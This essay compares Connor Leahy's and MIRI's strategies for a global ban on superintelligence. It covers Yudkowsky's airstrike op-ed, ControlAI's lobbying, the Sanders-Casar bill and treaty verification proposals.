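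Alioto replied that people work in data centers, and that Yudkowsky made no exception for allies or for a data center under the Kremlin. He thought violent language discredited any cause that used it. He preferred the example of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned peacefully against nuclear weapons, to that of the Weather Underground, a radical group that planted bombs. When Shapira described the target as a violator of a democratically approved treaty, Alioto correctly objected that this misstated Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky was writing about a country *outside* the agreement, which could not have violated it.

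### What Leahy has said about it

No direct defense by Leahy of the op-ed has turned up, though he may have made one on X or in one of his many interviews. His other statements show how much of it he agrees with.

Like Yudkowsky, Leahy fears extinction, which he told The Great Simplification in 2025 was his main worry. By 2026 he also agreed that the development of superintelligence should be stopped. According to the notes for his interview with the Modern CTO Podcast, he thinks the safest path may be to ban it outright "rather than pretend we already understand it". In his LessWrong essay that year, he wanted the ban to be global and strongly enforced, but that does not commit him to supporting airstrikes or accepting a risk of nuclear war.

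The op-ed's candor goes against Leahy's theory of antimemes, since Yudkowsky was betting that people would accept an unwelcome truth if he stated it plainly. Friends had told him that people outside the industry tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first heard about the danger, and he thought anyone that sensible ought to hear the rest.

### Private bombs and public ones

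A person can reject the attack on TSMC and still accept the op-ed. Both involve blowing up buildings full of chips, and perhaps the people inside, but a private bomber acts on one frightened person's reasoning, which Leahy distrusts. Under a treaty, several governments have to agree first, and the targets are warned and can avoid the strike by not building the data center. An attack on one company also leaves its rivals running, whereas a strike under a worldwide halt would stop one of the few projects still running.

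Yudkowsky also kept to his own rule against betting everything on an unlikely scheme. He wrote in his reply of 31 March that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die. He was describing what survival would take if many people changed their minds.

The case for leaving force to states does not depend on showing that private violence always backfires, and the evidence for that is thin. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest made no clear difference. Another commenter objected to treating states as predictable, since governments can also use force capriciously, and gave the example of the English Parliament, which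 fought Charles I because he was breaking the country's rules.

The hardest case is a country that never signed the agreement. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their members and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* thought Israel had made the right decision but pointed out that no treaty had authorized the strike and that it was illegal under international law. So the precedent shows that a state might carry out such a strike, but not that the strike would be lawful, and Yudkowsky's reply had relied on lawfulness. The country under attack would see little difference between the alliance and a private bomber, apart from the alliance's greater firepower.

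Such a country might not back down, either. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined China threatening airstrikes on Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The writer put the chance of American compliance below 1%. Yudkowsky had in mind a stronger coalition of the United States, Britain and China against Russia. But Russia also has nuclear weapons and might be just as unwilling to give in.

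Whether that risk is worth taking depends mostly on how likely AI is to kill everyone. The same writer allowed that the plan might make sense for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky. A LessWrong commenter who put the danger at about 1% called the proposals deranged at that level, but said that at 50% or more everybody would join the crusade against the machines. Someone replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research, though justifying research is a long way from justifying a nuclear war.

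Leahy's distrust of desperate reasoning also applies to governments. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The strike Yudkowsky described would also begin with an intelligence report, and the officials reading it would believe that everyone on Earth might die if they did nothing.

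## Politics and coordination: where Leahy and MIRI differ

Leahy and MIRI both want governments to ban superintelligence worldwide, a position they reached after trying to solve alignment through research. But they differ over how to get a ban, what is wrong with the AI safety community, and what people should do with the extra time a ban would give them. They may also differ slightly over whether ordinary politics can bring one about.

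### Two developers who would both rather stop

Stopping can be hard even when everyone wants to stop. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to stop or keep racing, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's score for each outcome, where higher is better. B's scores mirror A's.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

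A's best outcome is for both to halt, and its worst is to halt alone, because B then gets the technology and A gets nothing. If A thinks B is 50% likely to halt, halting is worth 2 points on average and racing is worth 2.5, so A races. A will halt only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to halt. B reasons the same way, so both may race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 4 each by halting.

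A and B might be confident enough to halt if they told each other what they want. But if racing alone were worth 5 points, A would do better by racing, whatever B did, and it would take a penalty to stop A. The scores also depend on what A believes. If A thought that any superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, racing would be worth nothing and A would have no reason to do it.

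### From research to politics

Leahy and his co-founders announced Conjecture in April 2022 with the stated aim of scaling up alignment research. Answering questions on LessWrong, Leahy said that in five years he wanted to be able to use a billion dollars to fund many small teams, each trying a different approach. The plan did not involve governments. He also admitted that Conjecture had no concrete proposal for proving that it would stay out of the race to AGI, and that he knew of no easy way to prove it.

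Leahy's limited hope for coordination in 2022 came from personal contact. He told Trazzi that people building AGI were overwhelmingly reasonable, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman answered his messages on Twitter. He strongly disagreed with Altman but thought it was a very good sign that they could talk at all.

At the end of that year Conjecture began hosting discussions between people in the field. It took the format from the dialogues MIRI had published in 2021, but used it as a first step toward getting people to act together. *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* says the reason was that coordination is impossible without "common knowledge" of what the various parties think, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too.

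By 2023 Leahy was looking to governments to slow AI development. He signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and before the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November he worked with ControlAI to press for a halt to AGI development. In LessWrong comments that appear to date from the same year, he called regulation the likeliest way to buy significant time. He wanted a legal limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and suggested holding developers criminally liable for any damage their models caused. He thought AI was improving so fast because computing power and software were both growing exponentially. A limit would address the computing power, but he wasn't sure any policy could stop the software from improving.

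### The accusation of lying

Later in 2023 Leahy and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", which accused many people in AI safety of misleading the public. They had met many who privately thought AGI development should stop but publicly asked for something milder because they considered a halt politically impossible. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. Some of these people said they had to stay within the Overton window, the range of opinions the public takes seriously. Leahy and Alfour replied that anyone who feels constrained by the window also helps set it, and that a halt would stop sounding extreme if everyone who wanted one said so.

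Their main example was Responsible Scaling Policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and pause if its safeguards fall behind. They complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used these policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. They accused Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, of "the loudest silence", though they gave no evidence of what he privately believed. They named Yudkowsky and Soares as the clearest examples of the very few people who consistently and publicly called for a stop.

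The post also said that many heads of AI companies privately wanted progress to stop, but kept quiet because saying so would hurt them in the race. If so, A and B each underestimate how willing the other is to stop, and honesty could change what both of them do. But a developer that plans to race can also say that it would rather not, so the statement alone doesn't show what it will do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to build AI afterward.

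The most upvoted comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post objected to the word "lie". The commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. This is right, but most of the accusation still holds, because Leahy and Alfour were mainly asking people to say openly what they would prefer. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two, complained about readers who insisted that lies of omission are not lies. The argument over the word probably hurt the post somewhat, since the post was meant to get the people it accused to speak up.

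In 2024 Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium* with Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI. It is a treatise of more than 100 pages on why companies are racing to build AGI, how this could lead to extinction and what people can do about it. Leahy discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. The topics included the companies' motives and the need for a science of intelligence.

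### ControlAI and the American bill

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI tells as many people as possible about the risk of extinction, helps them write to their representatives, and briefs the representatives directly. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It counts more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of its campaign. In the United States, ControlAI says it has given over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

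These figures measure activity and stated support, not laws passed. ControlAI also drafted a British bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. But it is a private member's bill, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Leahy welcomed it on LessWrong as the first American bill to propose banning the development of superintelligent AI. He wrote that they had introduced it that day, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, called it "forthcoming".

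The bill would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would check advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

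*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence very broadly, as any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call such a system AGI, and the ban might cover products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the same day, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

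By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. LessWrong readers had welcomed it without expecting it to pass. In the discussion *Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) introduce*, one reader thought it was better than most proposals they had expected but made the issue more partisan than they would have liked. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, which sets out ControlAI's strategy, warns that if everyone asking for a ban belongs to one small faction, others will ignore them or even push them out. Both of the bill's sponsors are on the left, so it needs Republican support to avoid that.

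### How MIRI came to the same place

MIRI started in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003. It began its mathematical research program in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy one in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the second program had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon 2024), MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement seemed so obviously difficult to get and enforce.

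Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, says two things changed this in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of his colleagues had expected, which made them doubt that anyone would solve alignment in time. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's op-ed was the most-read page on TIME's site for a week. Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

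MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it said it had become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the aim as convincing the major powers to shut down that development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in their 2025 book.

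At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities, and Bourgon's update includes the objection in a footnote. This person thought MIRI's real advantage was in research, and that it should use technical evidence to persuade government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. They did not expect much regulation within one to three years.

Leahy and MIRI changed course at about the same time. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in an op-ed several months before Leahy and Alfour published their post, which cited him, so Leahy knew his position. But Leahy had already signed the pause letter when the op-ed appeared, and he, Yudkowsky and MIRI were all reacting to the same events. The timing doesn't show that Yudkowsky led Leahy into politics.

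### What still separates them

Leahy and MIRI go about politics differently. ControlAI helps thousands of voters write to their representatives, while MIRI mostly produces written work, including a book, explanations of the danger and a draft treaty. Part of the reason is legal. Bourgon says MIRI's charitable status limits its policy work, so it cooperates with groups that have more freedom to campaign. The difference is therefore partly a division of labor, since ControlAI needs good arguments and MIRI needs someone to present them to legislators.

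Leahy and MIRI will also accept measures short of a full ban if they address extinction risk. MIRI's second choice is for governments to prepare an "off switch", the laws and technology to shut down AI development, even if they are not ready to use it. Leahy said that limits on computing power were not a full solution but would buy some time. ControlAI refuses to support policies that do not address extinction risk.

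It is less clear that Leahy is more hopeful about politics. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse. Leahy sounded much the same when he defended Conjecture's plan to build useful AI that stayed below AGI: "I do not think we are going to make it". He and Alfour claimed that an honest and united movement would win far more time than any company's scaling policy. ControlAI has also said that preventing extinction would cost $50 million a year, which suggests it thinks a ban is achievable. But a campaign has to sound as if it can win, so this is weak evidence of what Leahy privately expects.

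Leahy and MIRI disagree more clearly about what is wrong with the AI safety community. Leahy's main complaint is about honesty and power. He and Alfour wrote that people stay quiet to gain influence, and pointed out that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all have ties to the community. MIRI's complaint is about the research itself. Bourgon described the field as "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties" and included MIRI among those who had made too little progress. Leahy's criticism implies that the field could do a lot of good quickly by speaking up, while Bourgon's implies that even a completely honest field would not know how to align a superintelligence.

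No public criticism of MIRI's political strategy by Leahy has turned up, nor has any reply from MIRI to his criticisms of the field. The closest thing to a quarrel was an exchange in late 2024 with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and seems to have suggested that Leahy had lost the plot. Leahy replied that he might have, and would appreciate help finding it again, but that the remark confused him because he had published *The Compendium* only a month earlier. Another reader thought the two had similar goals and similar complaints about AI companies and funders, and guessed that Leahy was building political alliances in a way that offended Habryka's strong sense of integrity. If the guess was right, Habryka's objection was similar to a charge Leahy had made against others a year before.

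They also differ on what a halt is for. Bourgon says that Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align a superintelligence at all. They would first make humans smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. Leahy has talked more about improving institutions. He wrote that the best use of the time a halt gained would be to make the world better at coordinating and at working out what is true. He feared that even if alignment proved easy, people might first use weaker AI systems to spread so much propaganda that almost everyone ended up "functionally insane".

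Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, objected that campaigners mostly justify a pause by saying that AI might escape human control. If someone then found a solution, or one that looked good enough to politicians, the pause would end before anyone had fixed the institutions. Leahy's later argument that a safe project would first learn how to build an unsafe superintelligence gives a reason to keep the ban even then. But it is harder to explain to a legislator than the argument about losing control.

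### Rivals and verification

Many people object that nobody could check whether a rival had stopped, so a country that halted would hand over the lead. This is the outcome in which A halts alone and scores 0. The American bill would help inside the United States, because its penalties would apply to every company there at once and none would have to trust the others, but it could not punish a developer in China.

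MIRI proposes a treaty for countries that do not trust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and checks compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. Tracking should work best against the largest projects, which need huge numbers of chips. It would get harder as better software let people do more with fewer chips.

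Leahy has said less about how inspectors would check a ban. He supported limits on computing power in 2023, but he may since have lost faith in controlling hardware. According to an AI-generated summary of his appearance on The Jim Rutt Show, he called hardware controls a "streetlight effect", meaning that people focus on them because they are easy to see. He would, according to the summary, make it a crime to intend to build a superintelligence, and would eventually require developers to prove that an AI is safe before they build it, as with nuclear reactors. Such a criminal law could deter engineers in a country that enforced it. But it would not help Washington find out what was happening in a Chinese data center, so MIRI has the better answer on verification.

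Leahy has mainly answered the question of whether a halt would help China by blaming American companies for starting the race. When a LessWrong reader challenged something he had said on a podcast two years earlier, he replied that only American companies had been driving the race at the time, and that others had since joined. The reader asked what he thought people should do about China now. ControlAI's plan partly answers that question. In it, ControlAI admits that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and says the ban's supporters would have to bring reluctant countries on board with an "expensive combination of carrots and sticks".

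Both groups also reply, more basically, that nobody wins this race. ControlAI warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction wherever someone builds it, and MIRI thinks it almost certainly would. A government sure of extinction would gain nothing by cheating, but one that put the danger at a few percent might decide the lead was worth the risk.
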